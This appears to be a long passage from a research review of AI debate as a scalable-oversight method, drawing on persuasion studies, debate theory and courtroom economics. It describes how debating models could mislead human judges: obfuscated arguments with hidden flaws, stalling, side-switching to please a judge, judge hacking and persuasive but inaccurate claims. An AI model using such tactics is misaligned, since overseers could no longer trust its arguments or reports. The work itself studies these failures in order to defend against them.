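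The researchers also offer the related explanation that lying takes people effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, which readers may take for quality. They say it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems. They also count the higher win rates as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That support is weak because the questions had no correct answers, and a model's own opinion may have been the easier side to defend.

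Another of their results is a problem for OpenAI's proposal to let debaters choose their own answers. Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge's values conflicted with the model's opinion, then let the model pick a side. The models often switched to the side such a judge would probably favor, but they rarely switched when the researchers left out the description of the judge.

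Speaking order also mattered. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can answer what the first has just said, and nobody can answer its final speech, but neither advantage depends on being right. Researchers can remove these advantages by having both debaters write at the same time and showing the judge the speeches in both orders.

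### What happens when models become more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* that making a language model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. If judges rewarded truth, greater persuasiveness should tend to come with greater accuracy. In the experiments, 76,977 UK adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to change their mind. The researchers compared participants' opinions afterwards with those of a control group.

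Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, were the most persuasive. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a separate model as a judge to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the judge scored highest. This method, called *best-of-N*, is a substitute for training that takes less compute. It increased the persuasive effect of the openly available models by 2.3 points.

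Language models and professional fact-checkers then examined 466,769 claims from the conversations. Where a method made the models more persuasive, it also systematically made their claims less accurate. A likely reason is that people respond to the amount of evidence but can't check much of it in a conversation averaging nine minutes. A model pushed to produce more facts may start to produce false ones without becoming less persuasive. The pattern doesn't prove that the false claims persuaded people.

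People may not notice that an adviser is consistently wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, people discussed five reasoning questions with the same adviser. When nobody told them the correct answers, a model that always argued for wrong answers persuaded them 48% of the time, and one that always argued for right answers did no better, at 38%. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%. This feedback helped them learn whom to trust, which they could not do from the arguments alone. Of the strategies the researchers examined, flattery had the strongest link with success.

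De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested directly whether rewarding good arguments produces good judgment. They trained a small Google model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers at a time, compared every pair for argument quality, and received a reward for the answers that won. It was a decent judge by the usual standard. The researchers showed it pairs of arguments from Gretz and colleagues' collection, each in both orders. When its two verdicts matched, it agreed with the human raters 78.5% of the time.

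After training, the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it became more likely to accept a misleading framing from people asking for advice. But it also hedged less and used words such as "must" and "should" more. On ambiguous dilemmas, it changed its verdict 6.6% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options, compared with 14.3% before. A user might well take these firmer and more consistent answers for better judgment.

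The researchers expected better arguments to bring better judgments, but on the fables the judgments got slightly worse, by three points in one small model. This resembles *judge hacking*, in which a model wins more often by exploiting the judge's errors without becoming more correct. However, the drop was small, and the moral of a fable isn't a fact in the way the identity of a thief is.

### Ranking arguments by the attacks they survive

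If overall impressions are the problem, one remedy is to ask judges a narrower question. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, have a language model rate only how strongly each argument attacks each other argument. A fixed formula then computes the ranking. For argument *j*, the score is

s_j = (1 + β Σ_k D_kj s_k) / (1 + α Σ_i W_ij s_i).

W_ij is the strength, from 0 to 1, with which argument *i* attacks *j*. Attacks lower the score by increasing the denominator, and an attack from a high-scoring argument lowers it more. D_kj is how much argument *k* defends *j* by attacking *j*'s attackers, which GRASP calculates from the attacks. The constants α and β set how much attack and defence count. Every argument starts with a score of 1, and the computer reapplies the formula until the scores stop changing.

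Misra and colleagues illustrate this with four abstract arguments, setting α to 1 and β to 0.5. Here is the same example with invented remarks about the stolen necklace, which Colonel Barrow did not take:

| Remark | Attacked by | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Barrow hid the necklace in his coat. | B, strength 1 | 0.84 |
| B. His coat was in the closet all evening. | C, strength 1 | 0.65 |
| C. He could have gone back for it. | D, strength 0.3 | 0.77 |
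| D. Nobody mentions seeing him at the closet. | nothing | 1.00 |

The score for A is (1 + 0.5 × 0.77) / (1 + 0.65) = 0.84. The false accusation ranks above the true remark that would clear Barrow, because C weakens B and nobody has given C a strong answer.

Misra and colleagues mainly tested whether different AI judges would produce the same ranking. They used 7,000 machine-written arguments from 300 debates on public policy and similar topics. When six language models ranked the arguments directly, two models typically disagreed on the order of a third of the pairs. With GRASP, they disagreed on 19%. Simply explaining to the models what a well-defended argument is didn't help much, and it reduced agreement for arguments made in turn.

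The models' ratings of attacks also made sense on arguments written by people. For arguments from a debating website that pairs each point with a counterpoint, models gave the intended counterpoint an average attack strength of 0.76, compared with 0.38 for other arguments on the page.

GRASP scores had no relation to what people found convincing. In 5,717 online debates where people had voted for the more convincing side, the higher-scoring side won 49% of the time. For this test, the researchers rated the attacks with a smaller model that detects contradictions, so the result may understate what GRASP could do with a better judge.

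The GRASP study did not test whether higher-scoring arguments were more often correct. Its definition of a strong argument deliberately leaves out truth, and most of its debates were about policies with no agreed answer. An argument may not even need to be relevant to score highly. In a debate about giving young people's votes more weight, one of the top arguments under GRASP was that blockchain technology could count such votes securely. Few other arguments attacked it strongly, perhaps because it has so little to do with whether the policy is a good idea.

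### What changes when the other side can answer

Optimists can accept most of this evidence and still defend debate. The crowds in the argument-quality studies compared arguments for the same side, Robinson's raters compared speakers from different debates, and the people who talked to persuasive models heard nobody disagree. The quality of an argument can be a poor guide to its truth when the argument stands alone, but it can become a better guide once each side has a chance to reply.

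Arguments that persuade a lone listener could lose a debate, where an opponent can challenge them. An opponent could have asked where the figure of 112,000 deaths came from. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation, some of them false, also gives an opponent plenty to attack.

In the necklace example, a single reply can change the ranking. Suppose the closet was locked all evening and someone points this out in place of remark D. If the judge rates it as a full-strength attack on C, the score for B rises to 1.00 and the score for A falls to 0.63. The order changes because the side defending Barrow had a better fact available, but the formula contains no information about who took the necklace.

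Sceptics can answer that judges will bring the same tastes to a rebuttal as to any other argument. Barrow's accuser, for example, could say that the lock was broken. The advantage of speaking second shows that a chance to reply can help whoever gets it, whether or not they are right. Rebuttal added only two points of accuracy in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, though Kenton and colleagues found a truth advantage in debates where both sides could reply.

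In Barrow's case, a judge who can try the closet door can settle the argument about the lock. Otherwise, both sides can keep making claims about it, and the judge has to pick whichever sounds better.

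## The view that it depends on what the judge can check

On the conditional view, the debate format favours neither truth nor falsehood, and the accuracy of every debate depends, as in the argument about Barrow's closet, on whether the debaters can reduce the dispute to something the judge can verify.

This would explain why the evidence so far is mixed. If the judge of the prime-counting debate couldn't tell whether 51 is prime, Bob would have narrowed the dispute to the right question, but the judge would still have only his claim and Alice's to go on. The raters who liked the unsourced death toll, by contrast, didn't have to check anything.

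Supporters of this view need a way to say in advance which disputes a judge can settle. Otherwise they could call a dispute checkable whenever the truth won and uncheckable whenever it lost. Theorists have tried to supply the conditions for this, and it turns out that a debater must be able to find the deciding step and the judge must be able to check it.

### A game in which nobody lies

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study a very simple game called *feature debate*. Its world is a long list of features, each with a value from 0 to 1. The question is what value a function *f* of these features has. That value also lies between 0 and 1, so an answer of 1 can mean "certainly yes" and 0.5 can mean "fifty-fifty".

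The debaters know every feature. Both announce an answer, and then they take turns revealing features, *N* each. The judge can check any one feature, so an opponent could expose a false statement about it, and Kovařík and Carey therefore leave lies out of the model. The judge also knows how likely each possible world is, updates correctly on everything the debaters reveal, and ends with an expected value *f̂*. If the debaters answered *a₁* and *a₂*, the first one scores

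|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|,

and the second scores the negative of that. Each debater therefore wants the judge's final belief to be close to its own answer and far from the opponent's. The judge adopts the answer closer to *f̂*, and the *debate error* is the distance between that answer and the truth.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all three of its cables are sound. As far as the judge knows, each cable has an even chance of being sound. In fact all three are, but each debater has only two turns. The debater who says "safe" reveals two sound cables, and the opponent uses both turns to reveal irrelevant facts about the railings. Neither debater lies and the judge reasons correctly, but the judge still gives the bridge a 1/2 chance of being safe when the true answer is 1. A third turn each would have taken the judge to 1. With ten cables, all sound, and five turns each, the judge ends at 1/32,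 so a debater who wants to win should say that the bridge has a 3% chance of being safe.

More generally, if the answer depends on at most *N* features, either debater can reveal them all without help, so optimal play leads to the truth. If it depends on even one more, the error can be as large as 1, and for some questions it averages 1/2.

### Confusing the judge and running out the clock

One of Kovařík and Carey's examples works like a lamp with several switches, where flipping any switch turns the lamp on or off. Say there are five switches and the lamp is on when an odd number are up. All five are up, but the judge starts out thinking each has only a 1% chance of being up.

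| Switches revealed to be up | Judge's belief that the lamp is on |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 3% |
| 3 | 98% |
| 4 | 1% |
| 5 | 100% |

The judge changes sides after every statement and is confident each time. If each debater can reveal two features, whoever speaks last wins by revealing another switch if the judge favors the opponent, and an irrelevant feature otherwise.

A debater can also stall. Suppose the debater arguing that the bridge is unsafe reveals that a bolt failed an inspection. The judge becomes much less confident in the bridge, and the honest opponent must use a turn to show that an engineer replaced the bolt. The two facts cancel out, so the judge could have ignored both, but the honest debater has lost a turn. If showing that the repair was adequate takes three turns, the honest debater uses all three to answer a single remark.

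Kovařík and Carey suggest that if swapping the order of speakers changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a result that stays the same is only weak evidence that the debate does track the truth. In the debate about the ten cables, the order makes no difference and the judge still ends at 3%.

Debates go better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. The log-odds then simply add up:

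final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against.

Each debater does best by presenting its strongest evidence, and the order of speaking no longer matters. Suppose the judge starts undecided, ten clues favour one side and three favour the other, and each clue shifts the log-odds by one. A judge who saw all the evidence would reach log-odds of 7, or 99.9% confidence in the better-supported side. With three turns each, the clues cancel and the judge stays at 50%. With five turns each, the better-supported side leads by five clues to three and the judge reaches 88%. If the debaters present their strongest clues first, the judge can also stop early, once the trailing side can no longer catch up.

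These debaters can reveal single facts, but they can't make summary claims such as "there are 11 primes between 1 and 32". Kovařík and Carey think that such claims, which an opponent can hold a debater to, are critical to the success of debate. If summary claims were allowed in the bridge example, the honest debater could say, "All ten cables are sound. Name one that isn't." The opponent knows every feature and couldn't name one, so one turn would replace ten. But the judge could learn from the opponent's silence only because the opponent would have known about a bad cable.

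### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), a team led by Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. At first, dishonest debaters relied on familiar tricks. They avoided direct questions, so the researchers made both sides list their claims and then argue about one of them. They also used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them.

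To stop this, the researchers added *cross-examination*. They would save a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement, and its opponent could question that copy later. The copy wouldn't know what had been said since, so it couldn't adjust its answers. For human debaters, who can't be copied, the researchers proposed questioning a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that point. A dishonest debater then has to settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction.

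Cross-examination works against a debater who changes the story, but not against one whose answers are precise and consistent but contain an error that neither side can identify. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build this kind of obfuscated argument for every physics problem they were studying.

The debater chooses an intermediate claim that sounds relevant. It should probably be true if the debater's answer is right, and have about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the claim, builds on it, and repeats these steps. Each claim is plausible, but after enough of them the debater has some false premises to argue from.

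Formal logic gives an exact version. Suppose F is false, and A is a statement that has an even chance of being true and that nobody in the debate can settle. The liar argues for F from two premises, "A" and "if A, then F". An "if … then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the first premise is false if A is false, and the second is false if A is true. Exactly one premise is false, and the opponent can only guess which. The liar can defend each premise in the same way with a new unsettled statement, which gives four premises with one false among them. After seven rounds there are 128 premises.

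Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 100 chance of catching the error. If every step is correct, the check always succeeds. The table shows how little a judge learns from successful checks after starting with even odds that the argument is sound.

| Different steps checked, all correct | Chance that the flawed argument gets this far | Judge's belief that the argument is sound |
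|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 52.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 66.7% |
| 90 | 10% | 90.9% |

The opponent can't help the judge tell the flawed argument from the sound one. An honest opponent of the flawed argument says that it contains an error but they don't know where, and that each step has perhaps a 1% chance of being the bad one. A dishonest opponent of the sound argument says the same.

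Small errors by the judge make this worse. If the judge gets 2% of steps wrong, a single check rejects the sound argument 2% of the time and the flawed one 3% of the time. Barnes and Christiano found that in their honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest debater, which they considered unreasonable.

The honest debater might be able to persuade the judge to distrust any argument of this kind. This might work when the debate is about whether a number is prime and the number is actually the product of two enormous primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. A liar who says it is prime can claim that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without making progress on factoring the number.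 Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. The judge would then expect an opponent to find any mistake in the test, but wouldn't expect either debater to find a factor.

In physics, an expert who has solved many problems may be suspicious of an approach only because it feels messy, which is hard to defend to a beginner. Honest arguments can be long and messy too, because the expert has to spell out every shortcut.

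The evidence for the problem is a set of worked examples, with no count of how often liars won this way. The researchers also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. Still, the examples undermine the PSPACE result's assumption that debaters always find the best move. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, we can trust only conclusions the debaters could have verified with that power.

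### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, accept a limit of this kind and ask what debate can do within it. Suppose a person could verify the answer to a question by following a procedure with *T* steps, some of which call for human judgement. One debater, Alice, writes out all *T* steps. The other, Bob, goes through them and either accepts the result or points to a step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

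This avoids obfuscation because each step is simple enough for Bob to check. In the 100-step argument, he does up to 100 checks and the judge does one. The honest debater has to do only slightly more work than the procedure takes, on the order of *T* log *T*, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The name *doubly-efficient* refers to the limits on both the debaters' work and the judge's.

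People don't always agree, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says three-quarters of human raters would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters examine that study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, and Bob wins otherwise.

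Here the theorem also requires that a slight shift in the probabilities of the individual judgements change the probability of the final answer by at most *K* times as much. The number of judgements then grows with *K*². In the worst case *K* is about as large as *T*, and the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*. Even with *K* = 1, when the number is constant, the published protocol uses about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. Such numbers usually come from what makes a proof convenient rather than from a real need, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. But the theorem doesn't provide a practical estimate of how many samples are needed.

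The main limitation is that Alice must produce an argument that a patient person could check in full. She probably can for a contract or a literature review. The method doesn't help when an AI system reaches an answer in a way that nobody could write down as a series of steps a human can check.

### Making the critic give probabilities

In the prime-counting debate, Bob had to know which half of the range contained the error. The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes that burden. Alice, the *prover*, breaks up the claim and decides where to look, while Bob, the *estimator*, only says how likely each part is to be true. The moves are as follows:

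1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then produces a "yes" with the probability Bob gave, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He can say, for example, that exactly one of them is false.
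4. A second random draw marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and a fixed rule works out whether the main claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. Bob loses whatever she gains.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2 to argue about Bob's probability for it, with higher stakes.
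6. In the last round, a human verdict on the remaining claim takes the place of the random draw.

On average, step 4 pays Alice only if Bob has contradicted himself and she has correctly said in which direction.

Suppose Alice defends the flawed 100-step argument and, for simplicity, presents all the steps at once. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step therefore has a 99% chance of being right. These statements are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in step 4. She then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. She gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is correct, and loses 0.99 in the other case. Her average gain is zero, so obfuscation no longer helps her, even though Bob never found the error.

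Now suppose the argument is sound and a dishonest Bob says the same things. Alice picks any step, the human judge confirms it, and she gains 0.01 points. Honesty scores higher, but only by that much, because Bob could deny the whole conclusion while being almost right about every step.

The protocol therefore needs *stability*. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100. By contrast, ρ is only 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when 40 out of 60 do. That majority disappears only if at least 10 of the 40 are wrong, so to deny the claim consistently, Bob must give the 40 studies an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong. An honest Alice can then gain at least 0.25 by picking the study that Bob doubts most.

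An argument that rests on a single premise is also stable, with ρ equal to 1, because Bob has to put all his doubt on that premise. Instability comes from long chains in which every link must hold.

By the main theorem, if Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and has a stable way to break up the problem, her average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, where *d* is the number of levels of subclaims. Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with somewhat more computing power can also limit her average reward to roughly that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, so she does best by answering correctly. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/256, which is small but much larger than it would be with long chains.

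The first published version had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition given here.

The protocol still has serious limits. The bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2^(3q) for *q* subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, so it shows that he exists but not that training will find him. Guan and Hou's small models did not reach honest play. If the only arguments Alice can find are unstable, she loses even when she is right, because the protocol can't distinguish unstable true arguments from obfuscated false ones and rejects both.

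UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also points out that Alice could define a word one way in one subclaim and differently in the next, and a human who judges only the final claim wouldn't notice. Prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination, which can catch this.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* examines how much of a debate the judge must read. The *debate query complexity* of a question is the fewest bits (single yes-or-no entries) that the judge must look up in the question and the transcript to decide correctly.

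In the proof, Alice again writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one error. With *m* steps, the judge needs log₂(*m*) bits to read the location Bob gives, and three more to read the step's output and its two inputs. The total is about 10 bits for 100 steps and 23 for a million. Random checks by the judge would hardly reduce these numbers.

The figures are low, but they count bits in a formal computation, and a single human judgement about a study or a contract clause may take an hour. The theorem also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the obfuscated 100-step argument, Bob would need only seven bits to tell the judge where the error is if he knew, so the judge's reading time isn't the main obstacle.

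Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question whether the judge needs a second debater. They object that debate relies on two equally able models, one of which is truthful. They prove that a judge can instead question a single adviser if the conclusion would survive a small share of wrong human answers. For example, if a 100-step argument fails only when at least 20 steps are wrong, checking ten steps at random would expose a failing argument about 90% of the time.

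This doesn't work for every argument. Earlier researchers proved that if the result depends on every answer being correct, a judge with one adviser may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority view. That makes each answer more reliable, but an argument with 100 necessary steps still depends on all of them being correct.

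An opponent is therefore most valuable when a single error would invalidate the argument and the opponent can find that error. If the argument would still hold despite many errors, random checks may be enough. If a single error would invalidate it and nobody can find that error, neither an opponent nor random checks help much.

### Which questions meet the conditions

Debate works well for checking conference schedules. For a schedule that must meet *J* requirements, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves only that one random check has at least a 1/*J* chance of exposing a conflict, if there is one. But an opponent who has read the whole schedule can name two talks booked for the same room at the same time, and the judge can quickly confirm the conflict.

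Contracts are similar, since one misplaced comma can cost millions and a careful opponent can point to it. Many disputes about software are similar too. In an example from the prover-estimator work, an argument about a large change to a program narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the program uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest.

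The two sides of a dispute may face very different tasks. A debater can prove that a program has a security hole with one working attack, but a debater who claims it has none must show that every part is sound, possibly thousands of them. An opponent's failure to find a hole is good evidence that the program is secure only if the opponent would probably have found a hole if it existed.

Mathematical proofs are also fragile, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof with hundreds of correct ones. The prover-estimator researchers suggest leaving proofs to Lean, a program that checks formal proofs line by line, and using debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. Literature reviews and some legal cases may be stable enough for debate. The debaters must still be able to answer the subclaims, and the human verdicts at the end must be right. A bias shared by all the judges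 would make those verdicts wrong, however many studies there are.

Questions that call for long chains of expert reasoning probably don't qualify, and Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions require such reasoning. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer, but they can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step and that would justify the same confidence. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may recognise a rare disease without being able to say exactly how. If an equally experienced doctor disagrees, a judge with no medical training has little to go on except how the two of them come across.

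## Evidence from courtrooms and rival experts

Juries often have to choose between experts they can't evaluate, like the two doctors who disagree about a rare disease. English and American courts use an *adversarial* procedure, in which each party gathers and presents the evidence for its own side. Under the *inquisitorial* procedure, which is more common in continental Europe, the court does much of the investigating itself. Economists compare the two by treating a trial as a game between parties who only want to win. Whether opposition makes these parties reveal the truth depends mainly on whether they can lie or can only withhold what they know.

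### Parties who can hide evidence but not forge it

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when a decision maker can learn everything relevant from people who want to influence the decision. The parties in their model provide verifiable information, so they can withhold information but can't falsify it.

Suppose a builder's mistake has cost a homeowner between $0 and $10,000, in whole thousands, with each amount equally likely. The builder and the homeowner both have the repair bill, and an arbitrator has to set the compensation. If neither of them shows her the bill, she awards the average, $5,000.

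Suppose only the homeowner appears. He shows the bill if he lost more than $5,000 and hides it otherwise, so he is awarded $5,000 even if he lost only $2,000. The award is wrong by an average of $1,364 across the eleven possible losses. If the builder appears too, he shows the bill whenever the loss is below $5,000, and the award is always right without the arbitrator having to think about anyone's motives.

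A shrewder arbitrator could manage without the builder. She would know that a homeowner who hides the bill has lost $5,000 or less, and would award the average of those cases, $2,500. Homeowners who lost between $3,000 and $5,000 would then gain by showing their bills. She would now infer that a silent homeowner had lost $2,000 or less and award $1,000, so anyone who lost $2,000 would show the bill too. This continues until only a homeowner who lost nothing stays silent.

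Milgrom and Roberts reached the same conclusions more generally. Competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons strategically, understands the relevant facts and knows what the parties want. Competition isn't enough in general for an unsophisticated decision maker, but it is if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. For example, a second witness who also wanted a high award would not have helped the arbitrator.

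Real people tend to resemble the first arbitrator. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) found in laboratory experiments that people were not suspicious enough of missing information, so those who held unfavourable information often withheld it. Behaviour slowly moved towards full disclosure when participants learned after each round what the other side had withheld. An arbitrator does not need this suspicion when an opponent has the same documents.

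Now suppose both parties can forge bills. Whatever the true loss, the homeowner presents a bill for $10,000 and the builder presents one for $0. The arbitrator learns nothing, awards $5,000 every time, and is wrong by $2,727 on average. That is twice her error when she heard only from a homeowner who could hide the bill but not forge it.

### When silence counts against someone

The builder and the homeowner both had the bill, but more often an arbitrator can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to show. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, compared hearing from two such parties, who also can't lie, with having the arbitrator investigate alone. Although the arbitrator was, on average, as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure was still strictly better because it lets the arbitrator choose who bears the burden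 of proof.

In a simplified case, a pipe bursts and there is an even chance that the plumber caused it. The plumber has a 90% chance of holding records that prove what happened, and the householder has a 10% chance. Each shows proof only if it helps their own side. If the plumber is at fault, the arbitrator sees no proof 90% of the time, because the plumber hides any records and the householder usually has none. If the plumber is innocent, she sees no proof only 10% of the time. She should therefore rule against a plumber who proves nothing. She is then wrong only when an innocent plumber has no records, which happens in 5% of all cases.

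If an arbitrator investigated alone and had a 50% chance of finding the proof, she would have to guess in the other half of cases and would be wrong 25% of the time overall. But the adversarial arbitrator needs to know who is likely to hold the records. If she put the burden of proof on the householder instead, she would be wrong 45% of the time. If both parties had a 50% chance of holding proof, the two procedures would be equally accurate in this example.

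### Who has a reason to look?

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that two partisans may search harder for evidence than one neutral investigator. They assume that the investigator's pay can depend on the final decision but not directly on the evidence found.

Suppose a city will keep its old bridge as it is unless the evidence favours replacing it or closing it. If there is good evidence for both, the two cancel out and the bridge stays. If the city offers an investigator a bonus for any change, an investigator who finds evidence for replacement will stop looking, because evidence for closure could only lose them the bonus. If the city instead pays the bonus when nothing changes, the investigator can earn it without looking for evidence at all. If the city hires two advocates, and pays one if it replaces the bridge and the other if it closes the bridge, each has a reason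 to search for evidence for their side.

One could reply that the city should pay for the evidence itself. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that do this and concludes that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) consider a biased jury that doesn't notice that advocates present only the evidence that suits them, and treats what it sees as a random sample. The litigants can select results but not invent them, and producing evidence costs them money. The jury still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, provided both litigants choose to produce evidence.

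Two sides' selections of evidence can cancel out. Suppose 70% of tests show a medicine to be harmless, and the manufacturer and an injured patient each run 100 tests. The manufacturer shows only its 70 harmless results and the patient shows only her 30 harmful ones, so the jury sees 100 results and correctly concludes that 70% are harmless. The answer is right here only because both sides ran the same number of tests. If the manufacturer could afford 1,000 tests, the jury would see 700 harmless results and 30 harmful ones, and would put the figure at 96%.

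Froeb's later work is less favourable to rival parties. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that relies on the most favourable evidence from each side with a neutral court that averages a sample. The parties know more, but the extreme evidence they present is less representative, and neither procedure is always better.

In *Adversarial decision-making*, Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016) model parties who offer competing interpretations of the same evidence. A more extreme interpretation is less likely to win but brings a larger gain if it does. If the court can't tell perfectly which interpretation fits the evidence better, its decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely, more extreme one. The bias disappears as the amount of evidence grows or the court becomes better at comparing the two. This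 weakens the hope that the truth lies somewhere between two advocates, because the one who exaggerates more can shift the middle towards their side.

### What cross-examination adds

Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, find that cross-examination can make verdicts worse, though lawyers often trust it. Parties in their model can't lie but may withhold evidence, and cross-examination gives the court imperfect information about whether they did, so an honest witness sometimes fails the test. Barnes and Christiano used a version of cross-examination to stop AI debaters from changing their story.

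Suppose the plaintiff's evidence leaves the court 70% confident that the plaintiff is right. Without cross-examination, the court finds for the plaintiff and is wrong 30% of the time. The defendant's lawyer picks questions that make the plaintiff's witnesses fail as often as possible, as long as a failure is still enough to change the verdict. Say the witnesses fail half the time, and a failure lowers the court's confidence to 50% while a pass raises it to 90%. Fluet and Lanzi assume that the defendant wins ties.

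| Result of cross-examination | Share of cases | Winner | Chance that the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses fail | 50% | Defendant | 50% |
| Witnesses pass | 50% | Plaintiff | 10% |

The overall error rate is still 30%, but most of the mistakes now favour the defendant instead of the plaintiff. The plaintiff also has less reason to gather evidence, since evidence is less likely to lead to a win, so verdicts become less accurate on average.

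The remedy is *redirect examination*, in which the plaintiff's own lawyer questions the witnesses again. This restores the credibility of some dishonest witnesses, but it helps honest ones more, so the court makes fewer errors with the evidence it has. The plaintiff may still search less for evidence than if there were no cross-examination, so the net effect can be positive or negative.

Studies of mock jurors also give reason for doubt. *Expert Evidence*, a summary of research by the psychologist Margaret Kovera and others, reports that cross-examination doesn't seem to make jurors better at noticing flawed research methods. An opposing expert who criticises the methods tends to make jurors more sceptical of expert evidence in general, without helping them tell good evidence from bad.

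### Early experiments on procedure

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker ran some of the first experiments that compared the two procedures. In one, law students acting as lawyers could buy facts about a case. When the early facts went against one side, students who represented that side searched harder than students who worked for the court. Their extra searching supports the idea that partisans are diligent, but it also gave the judge a more evenly balanced set of facts than the case contained, so a weak case looked stronger than it was. Another of their experiments favoured adversarial presentation, which reduced the influence of expectations that the researchers had given people before they heard the case.

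Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) tested whether an adversarial procedure or questioning by a judge was better at bringing out a hidden fact that would damage one party. When only that party knew the fact, questioning by the judge brought it out more often. When the opponent had some information about it, the adversarial procedure did better. An opponent can't ask about something they have no reason to suspect, and Bob faces much the same difficulty when he can't find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

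### Rival experts who are free to lie

In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) dropped the assumption that experts can't lie. Their 324 participants answered maths problems from a university admissions test, each with two possible answers. They had 60 seconds per problem, gained 50 cents for a correct answer and lost 50 cents for a wrong one.

Before each problem, the experimenters picked two participants at random and showed them the answer. These two "experts" each told the others "a" or "b". One earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly and lost 50 cents for every listener who didn't. The other had the opposite incentive. Everyone knew the payoffs, but the listeners didn't know which expert was which.

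Game theorists call such statements *cheap talk*, because there is no penalty for lying and nobody checks. In theory, the listeners should ignore both experts. To see what would help, the researchers ran versions in which they fined experts for lying, or secretly replaced false statements with true ones before anyone heard them. In the versions with a 50% chance of a check, they rolled a die to decide whether to check. In another version, the experts exchanged reasons for up to three rounds, and the listeners read a transcript.

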